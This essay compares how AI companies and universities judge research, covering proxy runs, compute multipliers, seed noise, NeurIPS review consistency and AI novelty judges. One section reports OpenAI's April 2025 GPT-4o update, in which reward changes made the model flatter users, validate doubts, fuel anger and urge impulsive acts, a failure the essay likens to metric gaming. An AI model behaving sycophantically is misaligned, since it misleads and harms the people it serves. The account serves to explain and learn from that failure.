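# Model improvement and publishable novelty as criteria of successful AI research

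## What counts as success in AI research at a company and at a university?

Artificial intelligence research happens mainly in companies and universities, which judge its success differently. Frontier companies, which train the most capable general AI models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, mostly judge a change by whether it makes their next model better. University researchers mostly need other experts to find their work new and sound enough to publish. Many projects meet both criteria, but plenty meet only one. The difference has begun to matter outside the profession because AI systems now do part of this research, and people disagree about how soon they will do all of it.

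Two hypothetical projects illustrate the difference. In the first, an engineer at a frontier company notices that the web text used to train its models contains millions of near-identical cookie notices and shipping policies. She writes a filter of about thirty lines of code to remove them. Trained on the cleaner text, the model predicts language slightly better and scores half a point higher on a programming test. Her colleagues use the filter for the next model. If she submitted the work to a conference, reviewers would probably reject it as routine, because it contains no new idea. Developers have cleaned web text for as long as they have trained on it.

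Meanwhile, a doctoral student derives a new training method from a short, beautiful mathematical argument. Small models learn faster with it than with the usual method. Reviewers admire the paper, a good conference accepts it, and the student has a thesis chapter. A team at the same company then tries the method on a large model, finds no improvement, and drops it within two weeks without telling anyone outside.

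### The two criteria

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. In a training run, a computer sets these numbers by feeding the model text, having it predict what comes next, and adjusting the numbers slightly after each batch to improve the predictions. Training the largest models takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips.

Loss is the usual measure of how far a model's predictions miss, so lower is better. For a language model, it is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word or word fragment that came next. If the model gave the right fragment a probability of 0.5, the loss on that fragment is about 0.69; at 0.1, it is about 2.30. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as programming problems with automatic tests. Companies use loss, training speed and private benchmarks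 to compare versions of their own models, and any such measurement counts here as an internal metric.

Universities judge research through peer review. Conference organisers or journal editors send a manuscript to several researchers in the same field, who score it and recommend accepting or rejecting it. In machine learning, the most important venues are a few large annual conferences, above all NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR.

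Research succeeds under the **model-improvement criterion** if the change it proposes makes the next model better on the developer's own measurements. It succeeds under the **publishable-novelty criterion** if expert reviewers judge it new, sound and significant enough to publish. The engineer's filter meets only the first criterion, and the student's method meets only the second.

### Who judges, and who sees the result

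OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes much of AI research as a labour-intensive process whose goal is to get an improvement into one of the company's core models. Researchers have to design the improvement, write evaluations, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and then add the successful ideas to a core training run. A failure at any of these steps can delay the whole process, so a person who repairs the testing infrastructure may contribute as much to the next model as the person who had the idea.

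*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses a similarly broad definition. It defines AI research and development as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems, including data collection and hardware as well as new algorithms. The report separates the typical tasks of research scientists, such as forming hypotheses and interpreting odd results, from those of research engineers, such as fixing bugs and finding efficiency gains. Both kinds of work earn full credit under the model-improvement criterion, but paper reviewers give very little credit for a bug fix, however much computation it saves.

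At a company, the goal of AI research can be simply to reach a target score. Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight researchers, one of whom gave this example of an open-ended task: the model scores 75% on some test, the team needs 80%, and somebody has to work out how to get there. Any method that achieved this would do, whether or not it was new.

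At a company, the judges of a researcher's work are colleagues who run the comparison or decide what goes into the main training run. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, so even there decisions do not rest on the metric alone. The researcher's reward is having the work included in the next model. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The more sceptical among them said that frontier companies answer to investors while academics answer to reviewers, and thought this tempted companies to exaggerate. That complaint concerns what companies tell the public, though, whereas an engineer who wrongly convinces herself that a filter works only makes her own employer's model worse.

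At a university, success means getting papers accepted by reviewers who are usually strangers to the author. A few accepted papers are enough for a doctorate, and a longer list in the right venues makes the author a candidate for an academic post. Academics told Field and colleagues that peer review rewards critical analysis, and one professor described the resulting attitude as "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough." Authors therefore write for reviewers who look for flaws, including a lack of novelty. Scoring varies by venue, and reviewers sometimes disagree.

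The two systems also differ in who can see the results. Anyone can read a published paper, try to repeat the work, and build on it or criticize it. A successful company experiment may reach the public only later, as a somewhat better product. Toner and colleagues report that companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them. The public is even less likely to learn about failed experiments. In the invented case, other academics could keep citing the student's method for years, because the people who know that it does nothing for a large model have no reason to say so.

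Outside evaluation does not fully close this gap. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators of their models could publish, out of concern for trade secrets.

### How industrial groups came to publish less

For years the leading industrial groups judged much of their work as universities did. OpenAI started as a non-profit, and its founders wrote in *Introducing OpenAI* (2015) that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" and that the organisation would share any patents with the world. A few years later, when OpenAI had 60 full-time staff, its mission statement still promised publication at top machine learning conferences and ruled out keeping information private for private benefit. DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in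 2014, was similar. Sifted, a news site that covers European start-ups, put DeepMind's share of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022 at 12%, ahead of Stanford and Berkeley.

As early as 2018, OpenAI said in its *OpenAI Charter* that it published most of its AI research but expected to publish less in future, for safety and security reasons. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) withholds the model's size, training data, training computation and training method, citing "the competitive landscape" as well as safety. It does disclose that GPT-4 is a Transformer, a network design that Google researchers had published in 2017. OpenAI had built its best product on a rival's published research, which partly explains what Google did next.

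In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Brain, its other main AI research group, to keep from falling behind (Alba and Love, 2023). Two years later, DeepMind tightened its publication rules, according to a Financial Times report relayed by The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Seven current and former DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy before a study could be published, and said the aim was to protect the company's lead. These are insiders' accounts and not a published policy, but the agreement of seven people gives them some weight. In July 2026, PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* relayed another Financial Times report, that Google had within a year reassigned most of the researchers who wrote the original papers on AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the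 shapes of proteins.

Meta's case is more contested. In autumn 2025, The Information's article *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir in Its AI Group* reported that Meta now required its Fundamental AI Research lab, FAIR, to put its work through additional review before publishing. Meta had also pushed the lab to contribute more to products and spend less time sharing research that could help competitors. Yann LeCun, who co-founded FAIR in 2013, was unhappy enough to talk to colleagues about possibly resigning as its chief scientist. In a statement that heise online also carried, a Meta spokesperson said the company had not prevented researchers from publishing. Both accounts can be true, since an extra review slows and discourages publication without forbidding it.

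Companies have become less open about their models over the same period. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, attributes over 90% of notable new models to industry and finds that the most capable are the least transparent. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), developers released 80 of the 95 most notable models of 2025 without their training code. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose, reports that the average fell from 58 to 40 in one year. That drop overstates the change, since the 2025 edition added indicators and scored several companies for the first time. Still, developers scored low on training data and computation, the same details OpenAI chose to leave out in 2023.

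Companies have cited both danger and competition as reasons for this secrecy, and it is hard to tell how much each mattered. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts that some observers noted the secrecy began just as the models became worth money, when keeping them secret would let companies keep more of the value. The timing is consistent with both motives, because a model that is useful enough to sell is also more useful to someone who means harm. Whichever motive mattered more, improving a model becomes the safer project for researchers once they need permission to publish a paper but not to improve a model.

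### Where the contrast blurs

Companies still publish research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted 1,527 papers on generative AI from corporate groups between 2020 and March 2025, with an average of 78 citations each, well above the academic figure. Much of that period predates the stricter rules at DeepMind and Meta, and older papers have had longer to collect citations, so the count is a poor guide to what companies publish today. The papers' subjects are more informative. In the safety research that the study covers, corporate influence is strongest in alignment, which is the effort to make models behave as their developers intend, and in testing and evaluation. OpenAI also runs a blog for alignment researchers, which it introduced in *Hello World* as a place for work that it would not otherwise have published. Companies most consistently withhold how they train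 their models, which is the work to which the model-improvement criterion applies.

Academics also try to improve benchmark scores. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto won ImageNet, an annual contest in labelling photographs, by such a margin that most of the field switched to neural networks. They published the method and soon joined Google. Their work met both criteria, model improvement and publishable novelty. University papers today often present a new method with a table of benchmark scores in which it scores highest, and reviewers tend to ask for such a table if it is missing.

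Reviewers score soundness, clarity and significance as well as novelty, and high scores on the first three can make up for a modest idea. If the engineer had compared fifty filters across models of several sizes, explained why some of them helped, and released the cleaned text, she might well have had a paper, perhaps a much-cited one. Since 2021, NeurIPS has reviewed work on datasets and benchmarks in a separate track. Model improvement also has more than one measure, and a company may reject a change that lowers loss because it slows the model down or makes it behave badly.

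The same researchers can work under both criteria, since experts often move between universities and company laboratories. The researchers Owen interviewed, who came from industry, non-profits and universities, described the same daily cycle of hypothesis, experiment and result, with most of their time spent on coding and debugging. Companies and universities differ mainly in how they judge the results.

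Automation makes that last step more prominent. A research agent is an AI system that plans, codes, runs and interprets experiments over many steps. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anyone who builds such a system needs a way to tell its good research from its bad, and must apply it far more often than any conference reviews papers. Which of the two criteria is easier to check a machine's work against? And how much do company and university researchers disagree about when machines will take over their jobs because they have different criteria in mind?

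## How does a company find out whether a change improves its model?

The engineer has to show that the cookie-notice filter helps before her colleagues put it into the next model. She runs a series of tests, each more expensive than the last, so that she can reject a bad idea before spending much money on it. Frontier companies publish little more than an outline of this procedure, such as OpenAI's list of the steps that lead to a core training run. The developers of open models, which anyone can download, also describe the individual steps and publish many of the numbers. Most of them have smaller budgets than OpenAI, but the procedure they describe fits OpenAI's outline.

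### Small runs that stand in for large ones

The filter sounds like an obvious improvement, but that is little evidence that it will help. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), which recounts how the company trained an open model called SmolLM3, gives the example of scientific papers. Training on them doesn't produce a stronger model than training on ordinary web pages, even though they contain a great deal of knowledge, and it can make a small model worse, because their style is so narrow and specialised. The company's rule is to make no change without testing that it helps.

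The engineer can't try the filter on the real model, which takes weeks to train, so she runs a proxy experiment, a small training run used to predict what a change will do in a large one. She can train the full-sized model for a shorter time or train a smaller model. Hugging Face did both for SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was trained on 11 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). For most design tests, the team trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 45 billion tokens. Eight chips finished such a run in a day and a half, using about a thousandth of the chip time of the main run.

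The small run has to resemble the large one in the ways that affect the result. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes a difference between them that could easily mislead our engineer. Good text is scarce, so a long training run goes through some of it more than once. Reflection trained its model Beam on the code data 2.3 times on average. A small run needs so little text that it never has to repeat any. If the filter removes a fifth of the supply, the small run still has enough, but the large run has to repeat the rest more often. Reflection therefore shrinks the supply of text in proportion to the length of the run, so that the small run repeats its text about as often as the large one will.

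### One change at a time

The engineer now trains two small models that differ only in whether the filter cleaned their training text. This comparison is called an ablation. If she also changed the model's design, she could not tell which change had helped.

She scores both models on the same text, which neither saw in training. Comparing their training losses would mislead her, because the filter changes the training text. Hugging Face notes that a model trained on Wikipedia reaches a lower loss than one trained on web pages simply because the next token is easier to guess, which doesn't make the model more capable.

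Both models also need good settings. Before a run, the developer chooses several values, including the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move after each batch of text. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, measured how much these choices matter in models of 4 million to 268 million parameters. With only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, their results were too erratic to show how loss falls as models grow. The pattern was clear with 64 combinations, but they needed 256 to estimate it accurately. The smallest models were the most sensitive to these choices. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of combinations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

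A careless proxy experiment can therefore favor the method that was tuned longer. A researcher who tunes a new method for a month and leaves the old one on its default settings may well find an improvement that isn't there. That could explain why the student's training method in the earlier example worked only on small models. Lourie and colleagues studied models far smaller than a company's usual proxies, and they expect research on training data to need different techniques, so their figures don't apply directly to the filter.

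### The compute multiplier

Suppose the filter lowers the loss by 1%. To judge whether that is a lot, a company can estimate how many times as much computation the old recipe would need to reach the same loss. This ratio is called the compute multiplier.

Reflection calculates it in two steps. It first trains the unchanged recipe at several sizes and fits a curve through the results:

L(C) = a × C^b + c

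Here *C* is the computation used in training and *L* is the resulting loss. The constants *a*, *b* and *c* come from the fit, and *b* is negative, so loss falls as computation grows. The constant *c* is the loss that would remain however much computation one used, since nobody can predict text perfectly, and *L* − *c* is the reducible loss. Reflection uses the curve to estimate how much computation the old recipe would need to reach the new recipe's loss, and divides that by the amount the new recipe used.

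To take an illustrative value, let *b* be −0.05, and suppose the filter cuts the reducible loss by 1%. The multiplier *m* then has to satisfy

m^(−0.05) = 0.99, so m = 0.99^(−20) ≈ 1.22.

The old recipe would need about 22% more computation to match the new one. If the main run costs $100 million, the engineer's thirty lines of code are worth about $22 million of extra computation. The result depends heavily on the exponent. If *b* were −0.1, the same 1% cut would equal only about 11% more computation. A badly fitted curve therefore distorts the multiplier of every change the company compares with it.

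Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that every frontier company regularly finds multipliers, frequently of about 1.2, sometimes of about 2 and very occasionally of about 10. At the exponent of −0.05, these would cut reducible loss by roughly 1%, 3% and 11%, and the filter would be one of the small multipliers.

The multiplier also puts very different kinds of work on one scale. If an engineer rewrites the training code so that the same chips process 10% more text per second, and nothing else changes, the multiplier is 1.1. This is about the easiest improvement to check, since it only requires timing the code and testing that it still computes the same thing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a check of this kind, in which each new Claude model has to speed up the code that trains a small model.

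### Luck

Two runs of the same recipe with different random seeds finish with slightly different losses. The seed is a number that starts the computer's random choices, and it determines the model's initial parameters and the order of its training text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation in loss of about 0.008 across five short training runs of a 300-million-parameter model with different seeds. That would be 0.5% of a reducible loss of 1.6.

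This example assumes a spread of 0.5% and, as before, a true gain of 1% from the filter. If the engineer trains one model with the filter and one without, chance affects both, so the standard error of the difference is 0.5% × √2, or about 0.71%. The gain is then only 1.4 standard errors. With four runs with the filter and four without, the standard error falls to 0.5% × √(2/4), or about 0.35%, and the same gain is 2.8 standard errors.

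This matters because companies test many changes. Hugging Face ran more than 100 ablations for SmolLM3. If a team tested 100 useless changes, each with one run with the change and one without it, and accepted any that looked at least 1% better, about eight would get through by luck. Using four runs of each version would reduce that rate to about one in 400.

Four runs take four times as much compute as one, though, and few developers do them routinely. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) used three seeds for almost every main comparison, on models of up to 3.1 billion parameters, and called such repetition uncommon at that scale. *DataDecide* (2025) fully repeated its runs only at its largest size, 1 billion parameters. It stopped the repeats of smaller models early, since a prediction that needs many full repeats no longer saves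 much compute.

To handle noise, Reflection uses a threshold of 5%, because its team found that it could not distinguish smaller shifts in the multiplier from chance. At the illustrative exponent, a 5% shift corresponds to a cut of only about 0.24% in reducible loss, so Reflection's runs must vary much less than the 0.5% assumed above for the threshold to work well. The company also wants to see the gain at several model sizes, because chance seldom produces a gain at all of them.

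Noise is a larger problem in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's program adjusts it towards the attempts that scored best. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage, calculates how many runs, each with a different random seed, a team needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real gain at a conventional standard of proof. Given the variation measured in the guide, detecting a gain of 5 percentage points on a test takes 16 runs with the change and 16 without it, and a gain of 2 points takes about 100 of each. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed. Many published gains are around 2 points, and almost nobody does 100 runs. By the same formula, the filter's 1% gain would need four runs with the filter and four without it, as in the example above.

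### Larger models, then other changes

If the filter passes, the engineer repeats the comparison on larger models. Reflection calls its series of sizes a ladder. Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only about 23 billion for any one token. The ladder ranges from 0.3 billion of these active parameters to 6 billion, before the full model. Reflection trains each size on the same number of tokens per active parameter so that the runs are comparable. Reflection found little useful signal below 0.5 billion active parameters.

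The trend across model sizes matters more than any single result. Suppose a change has a multiplier of 1.30 at 0.5 billion active parameters, 1.15 at 2 billion and 1.03 at 6 billion. The change helps at all three sizes, but the gain will probably be gone at 23 billion. Reflection accepts a change only if it reliably improves efficiency across the ladder without making training unstable or lowering scores on other tests. The student's method would not meet this standard, nor would any published method whose advantage fades with size.

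Hugging Face feels confident dropping a change that hurts a small model, but it needs longer runs on models closer to the final one before it trusts a change that helps.

Accepted changes then have to work together. Four changes with a multiplier of 1.22 each would give a combined multiplier of 2.2 if their effects multiplied, but two changes may fix the same problem, or one may undo the other. If a colleague has already changed the training program to skip repetitive text, the filter may add nothing.

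The Swiss project behind *Apertus* (2025) tested each major design change separately on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, then combined all the successful ones in a model with 3 billion parameters. The combined model matched the final loss of the unchanged recipe with 30–40% fewer tokens. For a model of fixed size, computation is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the combined changes had a multiplier of about 1.4 to 1.7. Reflection periodically runs a similar test. It bundles many proposals, trains a model of the next size up with them, and adopts the bundle as its new baseline if the result matches the forecast.

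Hugging Face spent 276,480 chip-hours on SmolLM3's main run and another 161,280 on ablations, debugging and a failed start. Lourie and colleagues write, based on estimates for the wider field, that experiments now cost developers more than the final run does.

### The main run

The main run is the first test of the filter at full scale. Reflection trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, using 6,144 chips for just under four weeks, and then spent another four weeks on reinforcement learning with 10,500 chips. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, reports that its model with 32 billion parameters took about 56 days from the start of training to the first finished version. The run used a cluster of 1,024 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Although that is a small sum by the standards of frontier companies, the institute still developed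 the recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer and then simply applied it to the large one.

The finished model is the only full test of the recipe, but it is a poor test of any single change. Nobody trains Beam a second time without a particular filter to measure its effect. Beam's final loss matched the loss predicted from the ladder, which confirmed that the forecasts worked for the recipe as a whole, but the recipe could still include a useless change. The engineer may never learn how much her filter contributed to the final model, and her evidence will still come mainly from small runs.

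A full-scale run can also go wrong in ways that no proxy experiment predicted. Hugging Face had already trained SmolLM3 on a trillion tokens when it discovered a bug in the code that splits the model across several chips. Because of the bug, half the parameters had started with the wrong values. The loss curve looked fine, and the team noticed the problem only because SmolLM3 kept scoring lower on tests than expected, no better than an earlier model about half its size. They restarted training from the beginning.

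### What loss and speed leave out

Loss and speed are easy to measure automatically. A lower loss usually means a better model, though it only loosely predicts performance on any particular skill. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of test tasks improved predictably with scale.

A benchmark measures a skill more directly, but small models often can't do the task at all. A model that guesses at random on mathematics problems will still guess at random after a modest improvement. The Allen Institute therefore measures how much probability a small model gives to the correct answer, which can rise long before the model starts answering correctly. It also dropped some benchmarks because their scores were too noisy to guide decisions. It set aside four others and did not run them on Olmo 3 until the model was ready for release, so that the team could not gradually fit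 the recipe to them.

It is harder to measure whether people will find the model useful and pleasant. Amodei wrote that Claude's skill at coding and its style of interaction "don't appear in the scaling numbers". Developers check for such qualities partly by talking to the model, which they call vibe testing. At Hugging Face, vibe testing uncovered a bug that the test scores had not revealed. The bug had deleted every system message (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) from the training data.

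### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how a change can pass most of these checks and still make a model worse. The change was an update to GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT's users talked to every day. OpenAI had already released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in under a year. Such an update starts from an existing model, so it doesn't require a new main run. OpenAI trains the model on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score its answers for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. As in the procedure above, researchers often test many small adjustments separately, combine them, and evaluate the result.

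This update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, the model's memory of past conversations, and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

The combined model then went through OpenAI's pre-release checks. Its offline evaluations, which are benchmarks for skills such as mathematics, coding and chat, generally looked good. In a user comparison, or A/B test, the small number of users given the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its change of tone, but none explicitly named sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems, but its release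 checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

The company therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and the unease of a few experts, and it chose the numbers. It began rolling out the new model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

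OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs-up data probably made this worse, since people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI wrote this account itself, within days afterward, and claimed only that each change "may have played a part". The account is still fairly credible because it includes the embarrassing fact that OpenAI overrode its own testers.

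Testing the model on more users would not have prevented the mistake. A larger sample reduces the effect of chance, but people really did like the new model, at least at first. The user comparison may have been reliable, meaning that a repeat would have given the same result, but it wasn't valid, because users' approval was a poor guide to whether the model was good for them. OpenAI had also just used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, which trained the model to please users, and it then judged the comparison partly by the same kind of ratings. Nobody intended to cheat, but the effect resembled metric gaming, which means raising a score without achieving what the score was meant to measure.

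OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy to its release checks and planning trials with volunteers before some releases. It also promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when it can't measure them precisely and the user comparison looks good. At least in principle, a few experienced people who think a model behaves slightly oddly can now outweigh favourable numbers. The company is then relying on expert opinion, as a conference does when it asks reviewers to judge a paper.

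## How do reviewers decide whether a paper is new enough to publish?

Conferences rely on expert opinion for every paper they accept. Suppose the doctoral student from the first example submits the new training method to NeurIPS. The paper can have up to nine pages, plus references and appendices, and it must not reveal who wrote it. The *Main Track Handbook* (NeurIPS, 2026) describes the next steps, and other large machine learning conferences use similar procedures.

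### From submission to decision

Reviewers first bid on the papers they would like to read. The organisers use these bids to match papers with reviewers and exclude anyone with a conflict of interest, such as a recent co-author. An area chair, a researcher who oversees the reviewing of a batch of papers, replaces reviewers who don't submit their reviews.

Each reviewer then scores the paper from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent) on quality (mainly technical soundness), clarity, significance and originality. The reviewer also gives an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept) and rates their own confidence from 1 to 5. The overall score is a separate judgement, not an average, so two reviewers can give the same four scores and still disagree about whether to accept the paper.

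The area chair tells the authors which criticisms matter most, and the authors reply. They can report new results but can't submit a revised paper. If a reviewer thinks the student's method resembles an older technique, the student can explain the difference in the reply. Authors, reviewers and area chair discuss the paper together, and then the reviewers and area chair continue in private, when reviewers may change their scores. The area chair then decides, explains the decision in writing and goes over it with a senior colleague. Area chairs rarely overrule a unanimous panel, so their opinion matters most when reviewers disagree or nobody feels strongly.

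In 2025, NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers in this way, or 24.5%.

### What counts as original

NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers that originality "does not necessarily require introducing an entirely new method". A paper can also qualify by combining existing techniques in a new way, by evaluating known methods and learning something from the results, or by making a method more efficient. On a generous reading, even the engineer's cookie-notice filter could qualify, but a reviewer would still have to decide whether the field learns anything from removing cookie notices.

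The standard also depends on the type of paper. A theory paper needs no experiments. A paper reporting a negative result has to show that the result is surprising and important, and support it with deeper analysis. The company team that found the student's method useless for large models could in principle publish that finding, but it would first have to work out why the method fails.

For NeurIPS 2026, reviewers generally could not reject a paper because it resembled work that appeared online after 1 March. NeurIPS also asks reviewers who criticise a paper's novelty to name the earlier work, because authors can't answer a vague complaint.

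### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS has twice tested how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. In 2014, the organisers gave about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021), by the chairs who ran that experiment, revisits its results. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer et al., 2023) describes a larger repeat in 2021. The counts below follow from the figures that *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) collects from both.

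| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Both committees rejected | 101 | 580 |
| Share of one committee's acceptances that the other rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| The same share if both had chosen at random | 74% | 77% |

The committees disagreed about 25.9% of the papers in 2014 and 23.0% in 2021. Both committees rejected most papers, so they would have agreed on many of them even by chance. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other would have rejected about half (fifth row).

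The last row shows the result expected if both committees had chosen papers at random. In 2021 each committee accepted about 23% of the papers, so a paper that one accepted at random would have had a 77% chance of rejection by the other. The actual figure of 50.6% is about a third lower, which puts the committees' decisions roughly a third of the way from random choice to perfect agreement.

Huang also used ICLR's public scores to simulate two committees judging the same papers. The simulations suggest that the committees would have disagreed on 20–25% of papers from 2017 to 2025, with no robust trend. Those figures may be slightly too low, because the same method underestimated the disagreement at NeurIPS in 2021 when Huang assumed four reviewers per paper, the usual number that year.

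### How closely individual reviewers agree

Individual reviewers agree less than committees do. Researchers often measure agreement by the correlation between two reviewers' scores, which is 1 if they rank the papers identically and 0 if one reviewer's score doesn't help predict the other's. *Tech Overview*, Jiang and Ng's description of their AI reviewing tool, reports a frequently cited correlation of 0.41 between pairs of human scores for 147 papers submitted to ICLR 2025.

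That figure probably overstates how well reviewers agree when they work alone, because ICLR's public scores are normally the final ones, from after discussion. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) reports that, for 2025 submissions that were not withdrawn, two reviews of the same paper correlated at 0.15 before discussion and 0.33 after. Jiang and Ng excluded withdrawn papers only if they had no scores. Withdrawn papers tend to score badly, and including some obviously weak papers raises the measured agreement. Chance could also easily shift the result by 0.1, since their sample had 147 papers.

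Reviewers can come to agree more during discussion because authors answer criticisms well, or because a reviewer with an unusual opinion gives way. In 2025, ICLR reviewers raised 30% of their scores and lowered 1.5%. The 2021 NeurIPS experiment gives some reason to doubt that discussion brings reviewers closer to the truth. The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it, so discussion within each committee hardly increased agreement between them.

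Averaging explains how committees can agree fairly well when their members don't. Suppose that any two reviewers' scores correlate at *r* and that their errors are independent. If two panels have *k* reviewers each, their average scores correlate at

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

With *r* = 0.25 and four reviewers, this gives 0.57, about what NeurIPS measured. Using eight reviewers would raise it to 0.73, but the conference would need twice as many reviews.

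### New, correct and important

Reviewers have to establish that nobody has done the work before, that it is correct, and that it matters. AISTATS, a smaller machine learning conference, asked reviewers to assess novelty, soundness and significance separately on its 2026 review form.

Of novelty, correctness and significance, only novelty resembles a search problem, because the evidence lies in earlier papers and one match can settle the question. If somebody published the student's method in 2019, it isn't new, and any reviewer who reads the older paper can confirm this. To check that the method is correct, a reviewer has to follow the mathematics or rerun the experiments. Significance depends largely on whether other researchers will use the idea, which a reviewer can't look up.

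Novelty is hard to establish by searching. Finding no earlier version of an idea doesn't prove that none exists, because an earlier paper may have used different words or put the idea in an appendix. Near matches are also much more common than exact ones, so someone has to decide how large a difference is enough, which is a matter of opinion.

### AI judges of novelty

In *NoveltyScope*, Tian and Liang (2026) built a system that identifies a paper's main task and up to two claimed contributions, retrieves related papers, compares them with each contribution, and gives a novelty score from 1 to 5. Because it searches only titles and abstracts, it can miss an overlap that appears only in a method section.

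The system was tested on 50 papers, ten for each novelty score from 1 to 5. The scores came from the benchmark *Is this Idea Novel? (2026)*, which derives them from expert reviews. With two different language models and two ways of scoring, the system's average error ranged from 1.16 to 1.48 points. Always answering 3 would give an average error of 1.2 on this sample, so the best version was only slightly better than that and the others were worse. The language models were old by the standards of late 2026, and the ratings described research ideas rather than whole papers, so better models and labels might well improve the result.

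*rTaste* (Kanke, October 2026) tested much stronger models on 415 small experiments that AI agents had proposed as follow-ups to recent papers. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, both with the same literature search tool, each labelled every experiment as equivalent to existing work, a close variant of it, or distinct. Their labels agreed with a kappa of only 0.27.

Kappa measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

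κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

Here *p* is the share of cases on which the two raters agree, and *e* is the share on which they would agree by chance if each assigned labels at random in the same proportions as before. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Claude called 387 experiments distinct and GPT called 298, so *e* is about 0.688. A kappa of 0.27 therefore means they agreed on about 77.3% of the experiments, since (0.773 − 0.688) / (1 − 0.688) ≈ 0.27.

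Claude rated 28 experiments as too close to existing work, and GPT rated 117 that way. A kappa of 0.27 implies that about 25 experiments were on both lists, compared with about 8 expected by chance. GPT therefore gave the same rating to nearly all of Claude's 28, and to about 90 others. The models mostly agreed on the clear cases, but GPT was stricter about the rest. Choosing a shared threshold might remove much of this disagreement.

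The same two models agreed better on whether a finished experiment was valid (a kappa of 0.66) and whether it was valuable (0.59) than on novelty. They judged both after seeing the results, which probably helped. Kanke had no human judges for comparison, and people might not have agreed on novelty any better.

AI models that score whole papers can agree with human reviewers about as well as those reviewers agree with each other. Jiang and Ng's tool rates seven aspects of a paper, including originality, and combines the ratings using weights fitted to 150 other ICLR submissions. Its scores correlated at 0.42 with those of one human reviewer, while two human reviewers' scores correlated at 0.41. If each score reflects a quality that all reviewers perceive plus independent error, a judge who knew that quality exactly would correlate at about √0.41, or 0.64, with a single reviewer. The tool is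 therefore about as informative as one more reviewer, but much less informative than the best possible judge.

An overall score also doesn't show whether the tool recognised novelty or relied on other signs of a good paper, such as clear writing. Jiang and Ng cite earlier studies in which AI reviewers gave too little attention to novelty. *PRISM* (2026) reports that AI reviewers' statements about novelty are often well supported by the literature but don't fully match human judgements. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to June 2026, concluded that even the best models still failed to judge novelty reliably.

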